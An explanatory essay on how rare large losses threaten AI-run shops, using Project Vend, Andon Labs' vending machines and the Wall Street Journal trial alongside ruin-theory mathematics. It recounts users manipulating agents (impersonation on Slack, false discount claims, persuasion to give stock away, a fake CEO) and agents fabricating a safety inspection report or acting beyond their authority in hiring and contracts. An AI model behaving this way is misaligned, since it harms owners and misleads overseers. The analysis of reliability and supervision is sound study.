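# Rare large losses and how reliable an AI agent must be to run a business unsupervised

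## What is a tail loss, and what counts as running a business unsupervised?

An AI agent that runs a business by itself can do well on most days and still fail, because a single giveaway, fraud or bad contract can cost more than the business earns in months of ordinary trade. If that is right, an owner deciding whether to let the agent control the bank account unsupervised needs to know how often it makes very expensive mistakes and how much those mistakes cost, as well as its average results.

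Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued for a lower bar in *Project Vend*, its account of an AI-run shop in its own office. It said an AI does not have to be perfect before businesses adopt it, but has to compete with human performance, in some cases at a lower cost. The two positions are closer than they look, since human shopkeepers also fall for frauds and sign poor leases, and many of them stay in business. They differ mainly on how rare large mistakes have to be and whether AI agents make them that rarely.

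### What a shop asks of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools such as email, a browser or a payment account to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent sends an order itself, whereas a chatbot drafts one and a person decides whether to send it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that this raises the stakes of every failure, because people have fewer chances to step in before the harm occurs. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. As of February 2026, the report judged that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods yet ensured the high reliability that critical uses require.

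Much of the public evidence on AI agents running real shops comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded in 2023. It builds tests for AI agents, and its main customers, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, are AI labs that want to know how well their models work on their own. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of the shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs has since set up vending machines at other companies, a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm.

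The office shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, use email, keep notes, chat with customers and change the prices at the till. Though the shop was tiny, the agent had to do most of what a trading company does: sourcing (finding suppliers and choosing quantities), pricing, selling to customers who bargain or make odd requests, and paying for stock and labour.

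In larger shops, the agent also enters into contracts that bind the business for months or years. Luna, Andon Market's agent, signed up for rubbish collection, a security system and an internet connection, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The Stockholm café's agent arranged electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Both agents also recruited staff.

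In June 2026, Petersson estimated that AI was zero years away from running a vending machine company, perhaps two from running a retailer like Walmart and perhaps five from running health care, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). He attributed the differences to regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world. His ranking leaves out how much a single wrong decision can cost, which can be a lot even in a simple business if the agent holds a credit card with a high limit.

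### Leaks, bad weeks and tail losses

An imaginary shop sells 1,000 items a month at $10 each and pays $7 for each of them. Its margin, the sale price minus the cost of the goods, is $3 an item, or $3,000 a month. Rent, power and the fees for running the AI model come to $2,000, so an ordinary month leaves a profit of $1,000. The shop also keeps a reserve of $6,000 in the bank to absorb losses. A loss that exceeds the reserve ends the business, which is usually called ruin.

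Suppose first that the agent sets its prices 20 cents too low. The shop loses $200 a month, a fifth of its profit, until the error is fixed. This is a steady leak, in which each loss is trivial but all of them go in the same direction. Anyone who compares the monthly accounts with a competitor's price list can find the cause. A leak can still put a shop out of business. At the Stockholm café, the fees for running the AI model equal or exceed the day's revenue on many days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). But a leak shows in almost any week's figures, and the owner has time to act on it.

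An ordinary bad week is a matter of luck. The shop normally makes 250 sales a week, which bring in $750 of margin against $500 of costs. If rain halves sales, margin falls to $375 and the shop loses $125 that week. Good weeks make up for the loss, and the reserve would cover 48 losing weeks like this in a row.

Now a customer asks for ten laptops. The agent quotes $100 each, takes the money and buys the machines at $500 each. The shop has lost $4,000 in an afternoon, which is four months' profit and two thirds of the reserve. This is a tail loss, a rare loss that is large compared with an ordinary month's profit. The name comes from statistics, where the tail is the thin end of a graph of possible outcomes, far from the average. There is no sharp threshold for a tail loss, and what counts as one depends on the business as much as on the agent. A $4,000 loss would be negligible for a supermarket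 chain, so an agent that is safe enough for the chain may be unfit to run the corner shop.

The danger depends on the failure rate, which is the chance that a single decision or sale leads to a tail loss, and the severity, which is how much that loss costs. If one sale in 10,000 leads to a loss like the one on the laptops, the failure rate is 0.01% and the severity is $4,000. The shop makes 12,000 sales a year, so it should expect about one such loss a year. An owner who watched every sale for a month before leaving the agent unsupervised would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such loss.

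It helps to consider how often mistakes happen separately from how large they are, because an average combines the two. A shop that makes forty $100 mistakes in a year loses the same amount as a shop that makes one $4,000 mistake. The first owner notices the problem by the third or fourth mistake and changes something, but the second gets no warning and, depending on the size of the reserve, may be unable to continue even if the business is profitable on average.

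It also matters whether failures are counted per decision or per year. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under the shop agent's name, reports "dozens of decisions daily", including messages to vendors, price changes, stock orders and staff schedules. At fifty decisions a day, an agent makes about 18,000 a year, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 decisions would mean nearly two tail losses a year. Language models can answer the same request differently on different occasions, so a tester also has to measure consistency, which is how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

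### Giveaways, frauds and bad contracts

Tail losses in a trading business typically take one of three forms. In a giveaway, the agent provides goods, credit or discounts for far less than they cost, which can happen without anyone lying to it. One agent in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. A single purchase would lose only $49, but the offer became dangerous when a customer asked for a thousand of them. When a price is too low and there is no limit on how much one person can buy, the potential loss has no natural ceiling.

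In a fraud, someone deceives the agent about a fact, such as who is asking or whether a payment has arrived. Andon Labs describes people who copied an employee's profile on Slack, the workplace chat service, and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete the purchase. A fixed failure rate describes fraud poorly, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will repeat it and may tell others. If many shops use agents built on the same model, the trick may work on all of them. This is one cause of correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once. Bengio and colleagues list this risk for agents that share a base model, though they found little evidence of it so far in deployed systems.

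A bad contract can commit a business to a large loss that it pays gradually. Suppose the imaginary shop's agent signs a two-year agreement to buy $500 of goods a month that nobody wants. The commitment is $12,000, twice the reserve. The shop pays in small instalments, so for the first few months its accounts look like those of a shop with a small monthly loss, even though the agent committed it to the full amount on the day it signed. An oversized stock order is the same mistake over a shorter period. At Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, the founders signed the largest contract, a three-year lease, themselves instead of leaving it to the agent, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

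### Degrees of supervision

How much of this an agent can bring about depends on who is in a position to stop it. An approval step is a point at which a person must agree before a payment or order goes through. Owners can place such steps everywhere, in a few places or nowhere, which gives roughly four arrangements:

1. A person approves every payment. The laptop purchase stops here, provided the approver compares what the shop is paying with what the customer has paid.
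2. A person approves payments above a limit. With a limit of $200, the laptops still come up for approval. Smaller mistakes do not, and twenty of them at $200 cost as much as the laptops.
3. A person reads reports afterwards. By then the supplier has the money. The reader can prevent a second loss but not the first.
4. Nobody looks. The owner finds out from the bank balance.

An AI agent runs a business unsupervised when no person reviews its individual decisions before they take effect. The last two arrangements qualify, even the one with careful weekly reports. An agent that needs approval to spend above a set limit is unsupervised only in decisions below that limit.

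The scheme is weak because approval steps usually apply to payments. An agent can give away stock it already has without paying anyone, so there is nothing to approve. It can also promise a customer something before buying it, and the approver may learn of the promise only when asked to approve the purchase needed to keep it. Approvers also get tired, and if they start agreeing to everything, the first arrangement becomes close to the third.

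Most published experiments with real money fall under the first two arrangements. In the office shop, the agent's email tool could not reach the outside world and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, so every order went to the people running the test. For its later vending machines, Andon Labs kept a person at the final purchasing step, and in August 2025 its staff could still monitor almost every customer conversation by hand. Andon Market's agent received a $100,000 budget and a credit card, but Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when the same agent recommended dismissing an employee in the summer of 2026, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

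Accounts differ on how independently the agent runs Andon Market. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson described the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. The shop agent's post says that it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without anyone's prior approval. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGate, whose impression was that people still had to "rubber stamp" whatever the agent decided. A spending limit would explain most of the conflict if greeting cards fell below it and only larger orders needed approval. The agent's own account is weak evidence, since it also told a television interviewer about a tea that the shop does not sell. A log of which orders went to a person for approval, and how many that person refused, would resolve the conflict.

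A loss that an approver stops never appears in the accounts, so the profit figures from these shops reflect the agent and its supervisors together. To learn what the agent would have done alone, one has to look at the orders that people refused as well as the money the shops spent.

Andon Labs does not intend the supervision to last. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company presents the Stockholm café as a controlled setting for finding failures before agents operate without oversight. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with email, phone, browser and banking access. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list.

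## Why can a business with a profitable average still go bankrupt?

Without approval steps, the agent's mistakes directly cost the shop money. Even if the owner calculates that the agent earns more than it loses on average, the shop may still be unlikely to be open in a year.

### The break-even failure rate

A simpler example than the laptop shop is one that makes 1,000 sales a month at a margin of $2 each, or $2,000 a month, with no rent or other fixed costs. The owner keeps a reserve of $3,000 and withdraws everything above that at the end of each month. Very occasionally, the agent makes a mistake that costs $6,000, which is three months' margin.

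Call the margin on a sale m, the size of the loss L and the failure rate p. On average, each sale then earns m − pL, which comes to zero when

p = m / L

For this shop the break-even rate is $2 / $6,000, or one failure in 3,000 sales, because 3,000 ordinary sales bring in $6,000, just enough to cover one failure. Fixed costs make the requirement stricter. If the shop paid $1,000 a month in rent, each sale would contribute only $1 towards losses, and the agent could fail no more than once in 6,000 sales.

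Now suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 sales, less than a third of the break-even rate. Failures cost 60 cents a sale on average. That leaves $1.40 a sale, so the expected profit is $1,400 a month.

### The chance of lasting a year

The loss is twice the reserve, so the first failure ruins the shop. To survive a year, the agent has to get through 12,000 sales without one. If failures are independent, meaning that one bad sale makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of that is

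(1 − 1/10,000)^12,000 ≈ e^(−1.2) ≈ 30%

Here e is about 2.718. The shortcut works because the chance of no failure in n sales is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Of 100 such shops, about 70 close within the year, 50 of them in the first seven months.

The average profit of $1,400 a month applies only to months when the shop is open. On average, a shop like this is open for about seven months of its first year, so its expected profit for the year is about $9,800, rather than the $16,800 it would make if it stayed open for all twelve months.

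| Failure rate per sale | Expected monthly profit while open | Chance of surviving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | $0 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,400 | 30% |
| 1 in 30,000 | $1,800 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,940 | 89% |
| 1 in 234,000 | $1,974 | 95% |

An agent that fails once in 30,000 sales earns 90% of what a perfect agent would, yet a third of the shops it runs close within a year. For a 95% chance of surviving the year, e^(−12,000p) has to equal 0.95, where p is the chance of failure per sale. This gives a failure rate of about one in 234,000, which is 78 times lower than the break-even rate. An agent that reliable would earn only $174 a month more than the one-in-30,000 agent, so an owner who looked only at the monthly accounts would struggle to tell them apart. Such a low failure rate is also hard to demonstrate in advance.

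The margin affects the break-even rate, but it doesn't affect the chance of surviving the year as long as one loss exceeds the reserve. If sales double, the expected profit also doubles, but the chance of surviving the year falls from 30% to 9% because the agent has twice as many opportunities to fail.

The shop is much more likely to survive if the owner keeps $6,000 in the bank instead of $3,000 and refills it from the margin before withdrawing anything. The shop can then absorb one loss, and goes bankrupt only if another occurs during the three months it takes to refill the reserve. At one failure in 10,000, the chance of surviving the year rises from 30% to about 80%. For a 95% chance of survival, the agent can fail about ten times as often as it could with the smaller reserve, at a rate of about one in 23,000 instead of one in 234,000.

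### Businesses that reinvest

Many owners leave their profits in the business to buy more stock. Gains and losses then multiply, because each month's result is a percentage of the business's current size. Suppose a business grows by 10% in each of eleven months and loses 70% in the other. Its average monthly return is (11 × 10% − 70%) / 12, or +3.3%. Whichever month the loss falls in, the business ends the year with 1.1^11 × 0.3 = 0.856 of what it started with, so it is about 14% smaller. Steady growth of 3.3% a month would have made it 48% larger.

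The average is misleading because it adds up percentages of different amounts. After a 70% loss, the business needs a 233% gain to recover, which takes a long time at 10% a month. The compound growth rate, the steady monthly rate that would produce the same final result, is −1.3%. The arithmetic average would still be +0.8% a month even if the bad month wiped out the business.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, analysed the same trap in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who gets tips on game results over an unreliable private wire and bets on them at even money. If 60% of the tips are right, the gambler maximises expected capital by staking everything on every bet, since each bet then multiplies the expectation by 1.2. After ten bets, the expected capital is 6.2 times the original sum, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money at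 all. The whole expectation comes from that small chance of having 1,024 times the original sum.

Kelly proposed betting a fixed fraction f of current capital instead. If q is the chance that a tip is right, the long-run growth rate per bet is

G = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

and it is highest when f = 2q − 1, which is 20% of capital in this example. Capital then grows by about 2% a bet. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. The logarithm appears because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, so that the law of large numbers applies to it. It does not represent a view about how much the gambler enjoys money.

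He also described a case in which the ordinary average is the right guide. If the gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the expected value of each bet. The shop whose owner withdraws the profits is in a similar position when losses are small. But the gambler gets a new dollar each week even if he lost the last one, whereas the shop's income stops for good after a loss it cannot pay.

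### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory has built a wider research programme, called ergodicity economics, on similar mathematics. Here, a quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average for a single case over a long time. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a toss, but one head and one tail leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum. After 100 tosses, the expected value of a $1 stake is about $130, while the typical player has half a cent. If each toss instead adds or subtracts a fixed number of dollars, the long-run average gain per toss equals the expected gain.

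Economists have objected strongly to the conclusions Peters draws from this. In a 2019 article in Nature Physics, he accused expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of choice under risk, of making an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". The theory weighs each outcome by its probability and by how much the person values it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory can describe a one-time choice, so it needs no assumption about averages over time.

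They also give an example in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which is certain to leave the person with less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten every round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by an astronomically large number. The second process makes the person a multimillionaire more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the first has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm gives so much weight to the tiny chance of near-total loss in the second.

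Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor choosing between a safe and a risky asset. Maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility theory only if the investor's degree of caution matches a logarithmic utility function. More cautious investors should hold less of the risky asset. Toda argues that the programme adds little to Kelly and has produced too few testable predictions to count as science. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, also argue that no general theory of such decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023), Peters among them, reply that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding, and point to laboratory experiments in which their predictions differ from those of expected utility theory and perform better.

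The dispute is about what people do maximise or ought to, and the arithmetic of the shrinking business is the same under either theory. But the example from Doctor and colleagues shows a limit of growth rates as a guide for shop owners. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any business that could lose everything gets the worst possible score, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Growth rates are useful for comparing losses that a business survives, but for losses that would end it, the owner needs the survival probability and has to decide how much risk of closure is worth taking.

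### Lundberg's inequality and heavy tails

Insurers have studied the survival problem for more than a century, in a branch of mathematics called ruin theory, because they too collect a small, regular income and occasionally pay out a large sum. Tkachev and Abate (2013), in *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models*, define the ruin probability as the chance that a company's capital at some point falls below zero. Insurers normally start from the net profit condition, which requires average income to exceed average claims. A shop meets this condition by beating the break-even rate. A company that meets it and keeps its profits has some chance of lasting indefinitely, but the size of that chance depends on its reserve.

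The best-known result carries the name of the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here u is the starting reserve, ψ(u) is the chance of ever being ruined, and R is a positive number called the adjustment coefficient. The upper limit on the chance of ruin falls exponentially as the reserve grows, so each extra $1,000 lowers it by the same percentage. In the simplest version, R solves E[e^(RZ)] = e^(Rc), where Z is the total loss in a period, c is the income in that period and E means the expected value. R is large when income comfortably exceeds losses and small when single losses can be very big.

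Suppose the owner of the $2-margin shop stops withdrawing profits and lets the reserve build up. With one $6,000 failure per 10,000 sales, R is about 0.00034 per dollar. By Lundberg's inequality, the chance of ever going bankrupt is then at most 36% for a starting reserve of $3,000, 13% for $6,000 and 1.6% for $12,000. The actual chance for $3,000 is about 19%. An owner who keeps withdrawing everything above $3,000 is certain to go bankrupt eventually, so much of the risk in the original example comes from the monthly withdrawals. These figures assume that a failure still costs $6,000 when the bank balance is ten times larger, but an agent with access to the whole balance might well lose more as the balance grows.

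The inequality also needs losses to be light-tailed, which roughly means that the chance of a loss falls exponentially or faster as its size increases. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (Beck, Blath and Scheutzow, 2013) calls a loss distribution heavy-tailed if the expected value of e^(λX), where X is the size of a loss, is infinite for every positive λ. With such losses, the left side of Lundberg's equation for R is infinite for every positive R, so the equation has no positive solution and there is no exponential limit on the chance of ruin.

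In the Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the chance of a loss larger than x shrinks in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, a loss above $20,000 is about a third as likely as one above $10,000, and the same ratio holds between $2 million and $1 million. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (Jasiulewicz and Kordecki, 2013) gives an approximation that replaces Lundberg's inequality in such cases. If the reserve is large and earns no interest, the chance of ruin within n periods is roughly n times the chance that the loss in a single period exceeds the reserve. Doubling the reserve then cuts the chance of ruin only to about a third. In the shop with fixed $6,000 losses, doubling the reserve from $6,000 to $12,000 cut Lundberg's limit to an eighth, and doubling it again would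 cut the limit to about a sixtieth of that.

Light-tailed losses usually ruin a business through a run of bad results, which an attentive owner may notice. But with the most-studied kinds of heavy-tailed loss, Beck and colleagues explain, an extreme total typically comes almost entirely from the largest single loss. They call this the principle of one big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) also distinguishes small shocks that accumulate from a single shock that causes ruin by itself.

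Strictly speaking, a small shop's losses cannot be heavy-tailed, because its bank and suppliers will eventually stop extending credit. But if they stop only when losses reach a hundred times the reserve, R exists but is too small to offer much practical reassurance. Tkachev and Abate note that most published bounds are useful only for companies with a lot of capital, which rules out many small shops. Their own method computes the ruin probability numerically for any starting reserve.

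### An owner with many shops

An investor who owns 1,000 of these shops might accept all of this and still not mind. If each shop fails once in 10,000 sales, the investor should expect about 1,200 failures a year, costing $7.2 million in total. The shops bring in $24 million of margin if the owner refills each reserve straight after a loss, which leaves $16.8 million. Luck will usually move that result by only a few hundred thousand dollars, so the average is an excellent guide for this owner. Paying for an agent that fails once in 234,000 sales would make sense only if the improvement cost less than about $570 a shop each month.

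Peters and Gell-Mann accept that expected values can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but they set this case aside because they are interested in individuals. Without that sharing, a thousand owners with one shop each would have the same average result, but about 700 of them would be out of business by the end of the year.

Pooling does not require many shops. If ten shops share a reserve of $30,000 and refill it from their joint margin, the group can pay for five losses in quick succession. Its chance of going bankrupt within a year is below 1%, compared with 70% for a shop on its own, even though the agents are no more reliable and the reserve per shop is the same.

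This depends on the shops failing at different times. In a correlated failure, such as a model update that introduces the same pricing error everywhere, the ten shops lose $60,000 at once, twice the shared reserve. If every failure happened this way, the group would be no safer than a single shop.

Even a small amount of correlated failure removes most of the protection. Suppose each shop still fails once in 10,000 sales, but one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that hits all the shops at once. The average profit stays the same, but about once every eight years the group now faces a loss it cannot pay, which means an 11% chance of bankruptcy in any one year. Opening more shops does not reduce this risk, because the shared loss grows in proportion to the reserve.

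Insurance mathematics offers a partial parallel. *Ruin probabilities for risk processes in a bipartite network* (2018) extends Lundberg's inequality to groups whose members are exposed to overlapping sets of risks. Its upper limit on a group's chance of ruin depends on which members are exposed to which risks, not just on the number of members. The paper concerns insurance claims and cannot show how often AI agents fail together, so the one-in-ten share above is purely illustrative. Bengio and colleagues found little sign of such joint failures, so the owner of a large chain has a reasonable case for relying on the average, provided the agents' mistakes are independent. Running the shops on different models might help keep them independent, though the same trick can work on different models.

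### The premises that matter most

The business can be profitable on average yet have only a 30% chance of survival mainly because its reserve is smaller than the loss from one failure. If the reserve can cover a failure, it takes several failures close together to bankrupt the business, so the agent's failure rate doesn't have to be nearly as low. For known kinds of mistake, the size of the loss relative to the reserve is also the assumption an owner can check most easily. It is much harder to check for the largest mistake the agent could make, which may not have happened yet.

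The assumption that sales fail independently matters less, and it may make a single shop look riskier than it is. Suppose failures come in pairs because a successful fraudster returns the next day. For the same average failure rate, there are half as many separate incidents. The first loss in each pair is enough to close the shop, so the second doesn't affect its survival, and its chance of lasting a year rises from 30% to 55%. Clustering can hurt a chain, however, because failures at several shops around the same time can exhaust a reserve that would easily have covered them one at a time.

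The loss also has to be irreversible. If the owner could cancel half of the bad deals before the money was gone, the effective failure rate would be one in 20,000, and the chance of survival would again be 55%. Closure may not be final either. On average, the shop earns $20,000 before its first failure, which leaves the owner $14,000 ahead even after paying the $6,000 in full, and limited liability may reduce that bill. An owner who could put in another $3,000 and reopen the next morning would have good reason to rely on the average. The argument for a much stricter standard applies to owners who cannot do that, because they have no more money or because they lost the lease, the licence or their suppliers' trust when the shop closed.

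## What have AI shopkeepers lost through single mistakes?

AI agents have run small shops with real money since early 2025, which gives some evidence of how much one bad decision can cost. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's office shop, Andon Labs' vending machines in technology companies' offices, and a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In all of these, people could block many of the agents' purchases, and people caught the mistakes on record that would have cost the most before any money left the shop.

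### Metal cubes sold below cost

Sherry's *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* reports that the first phase of Project Vend ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, started with about $1,000 and ended with a net worth of about $770. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who sent it requests over Slack. Andon Labs staff supplied the goods, so humans handled every purchase, but the agent set the selling prices by itself.

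An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other employees then wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted them prices without finding out what the cubes cost, bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. Anthropic identifies this as the steepest fall in the shop's value during the trial. *What Is Claude?* reports that the sale cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was worth between $900 and $1,000 that morning, it lost roughly $150 to $170. Its net loss over all the other days of the trial was only $60 to $80.

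The people handling the purchase had no obvious reason to stop it, since shops normally buy goods that customers ask for. The agent's mistake was quoting prices without checking its costs. Some employees did talk it into discounts, but a shop that sets prices this way will lose money even when its customers are honest.

Another of the larger losses came from deception. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the head of the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models says one of his staff got $200 out of the agent by claiming it had already promised a discount. That is a fifth of the shop's starting money. Such tricks were common in the shop's early days, though it is unclear whether this one happened in the first five weeks.

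Most of the agent's other errors cost little individually. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. After someone pointed out that employees were almost its entire market, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

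In one of its best-known errors, the agent passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, replying only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed a profit of up to $85, about half of what it lost on the cubes, but its balance did not change. A missed profit cannot bankrupt a shop by itself, however large it is, but it leaves less money to refill the reserve after a loss. An owner estimating whether the shop will survive should therefore keep missed sales out of the list of losses, even though both show poor judgement.

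### Half a million dollars of goods for $40

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. More than 500 people had used them, and sales totaled just over $14,000. The agents ran on six models and chose the stock, prices and suppliers. People made the final purchases and handled refunds.

The largest error in Andon Labs' safety report began when an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 invented a "Happy Hour" to increase sales. Everything cost $1, including special orders for goods the shop did not have. The agent agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck electric pickup for $1 and three tungsten cubes for $3.

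The same promotion included the offer of $50 in store credit for $1. A customer asked to spend $1,000 on it. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit, then raised the amount to $50,000 when he told it to recalculate. It also let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he was buying, so he seems to have paid nothing. After another $13 of orders, he had $48,987 of credit left.

Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, about three and a half times what all seven machines had ever sold. That figure is the face value of the credit minus the bill. The real cost would have depended on how he spent the credit. At normal prices, the shop would have paid its suppliers somewhat less than $49,000 for the goods. At $1 an item, he could have bought almost 49,000 items, with no sensible limit on what they could have cost the shop.

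When someone questioned whether the promotion was affordable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message. It estimated that the promised goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. That cost is 35 times the machines' total sales. The estimate may be very inaccurate, since in the same message the agent described the $1,000 that the customer had paid in credit as a major injection of cash. Even a tenth of the estimated cost would have ended the business, which had a balance of about $1,001.

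The agent then cancelled the Happy Hour orders, and Andon Labs reports no cash loss from them. The $49,000 and the $493,345 both came from one decision to sell everything at $1, so they should not be added together. After that decision, nearly every order was a loss. Counting each underpriced order as a separate failure would make the agent seem to fail far more often than it did, so the promotion is better counted as one very severe failure.

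Promising MacBooks at $5 could have been similarly expensive. If each laptop cost $1,000, selling fifteen would have lost the shop $14,925, slightly more than the reported $14,000 of sales. The copied staff profile fooled the agent because its Slack connection showed only a user's name, but the person making the purchases stopped the order.

In another case, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing terms, but a human reviewer blocked it. The enquiry would not have bound the shop to anything, but it might have led to negotiations over a contract that cost far more than the shop could afford.

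Some errors cost nothing until something else goes wrong. When an Andon Labs employee asked an agent for the latest monthly safety inspection report, the agent invented one, with a link and a summary stating that inspectors had found no fire hazards. This cost nothing at the time, but if a landlord or insurer had relied on the report and a fire had followed, the shop could have faced a claim that nobody would have foreseen from its sales figures.

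### Onions, wages and gold

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and opened branches in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock and could collect payment before ordering, which made another loss like the one on the metal cubes less likely. It still needed a person to make purchases. The shop's ordinary results improved. The most serious incidents Anthropic describes involve promises more than purchases.

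An engineer asked the agent to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The agent and a second agent acting as its manager both favoured the idea and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the market price had risen by January, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

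The shop's loss at a January price of P dollars a pound would have been

400 × (P − 0.65)

The shop would lose $60 if the price reached 80 cents, the top of the range the agents had found, and $260 if the price doubled from 65 cents to $1.30. The contract did not cap the loss. The shop also had no plan to buy onions, whose rise in value would have offset the loss, so it was simply betting on the price.

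The plan was also illegal, because the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Another employee pointed this out, and the manager agent cancelled it. The likely trading loss on 400 pounds of onions was small, but a regulator could have imposed a penalty out of proportion to their price. The approval step for purchases might not have helped, because no payment was due until January, and by then the shop would already have been bound by the contract.

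The agent made a similar mistake when an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. It offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. It withdrew the offer when another employee objected. A guard working 40 hours a week would have cost $400 a week, about the same as the $408.75 in revenue the shop made on a day the manager agent called excellent. An employee who accepted might also have had a claim for unpaid wages.

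Staff also tried to buy gold bars from the agent below the market price, though Anthropic mentions no completed sale. Gold would be particularly risky for this agent to sell. Most people want only one or two tungsten cubes, but anyone can resell gold quickly at close to a published price, so buyers would keep ordering as long as the shop could deliver. If the agent sold $4,000 bars for $3,600, it would lose $400 on each, and three sales would bankrupt a shop with $1,000.

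During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one employee persuaded the shop agent that a colleague had won, and the agent announced that this colleague was now the actual chief executive. This was the oddest incident, and although it involved no money, the people running the project had to take back control. In a business without supervisors, someone in that position could have authorised almost any of the transactions above.

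### A shop that gave away its stock

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs took the experiment outside Anthropic, putting an agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks with a starting balance of $1,000. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen but no locks or sensors, so customers paid on trust. The first version of the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran for about a week, and the journalist in charge of the trial had to approve every purchase.

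When only a handful of people were in the chat, the agent refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent over several hours and persuaded it to give away everything in the machine for two hours. Another got it to stop charging altogether by citing an invented company rule. Around the same time, the agent approved purchases of a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away when they arrived.

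By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, so it had lost at least its whole starting balance. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars. The staff returned the PlayStation, and a refund may explain the difference. On either figure, this was the worst realised loss in any of the trials relative to the shop's funds. The shop would have been insolvent in its first week if it had depended on its own money, but its sponsors, like an owner who can put in more money, carried on with a new version.

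The loss happened even though a person was approving every purchase. That person was a journalist writing about the experiment, who had no money at stake and little reason to refuse an entertaining order. An owner would probably have rejected the PlayStation, but approving purchases would not have stopped the agent from setting every price to zero.

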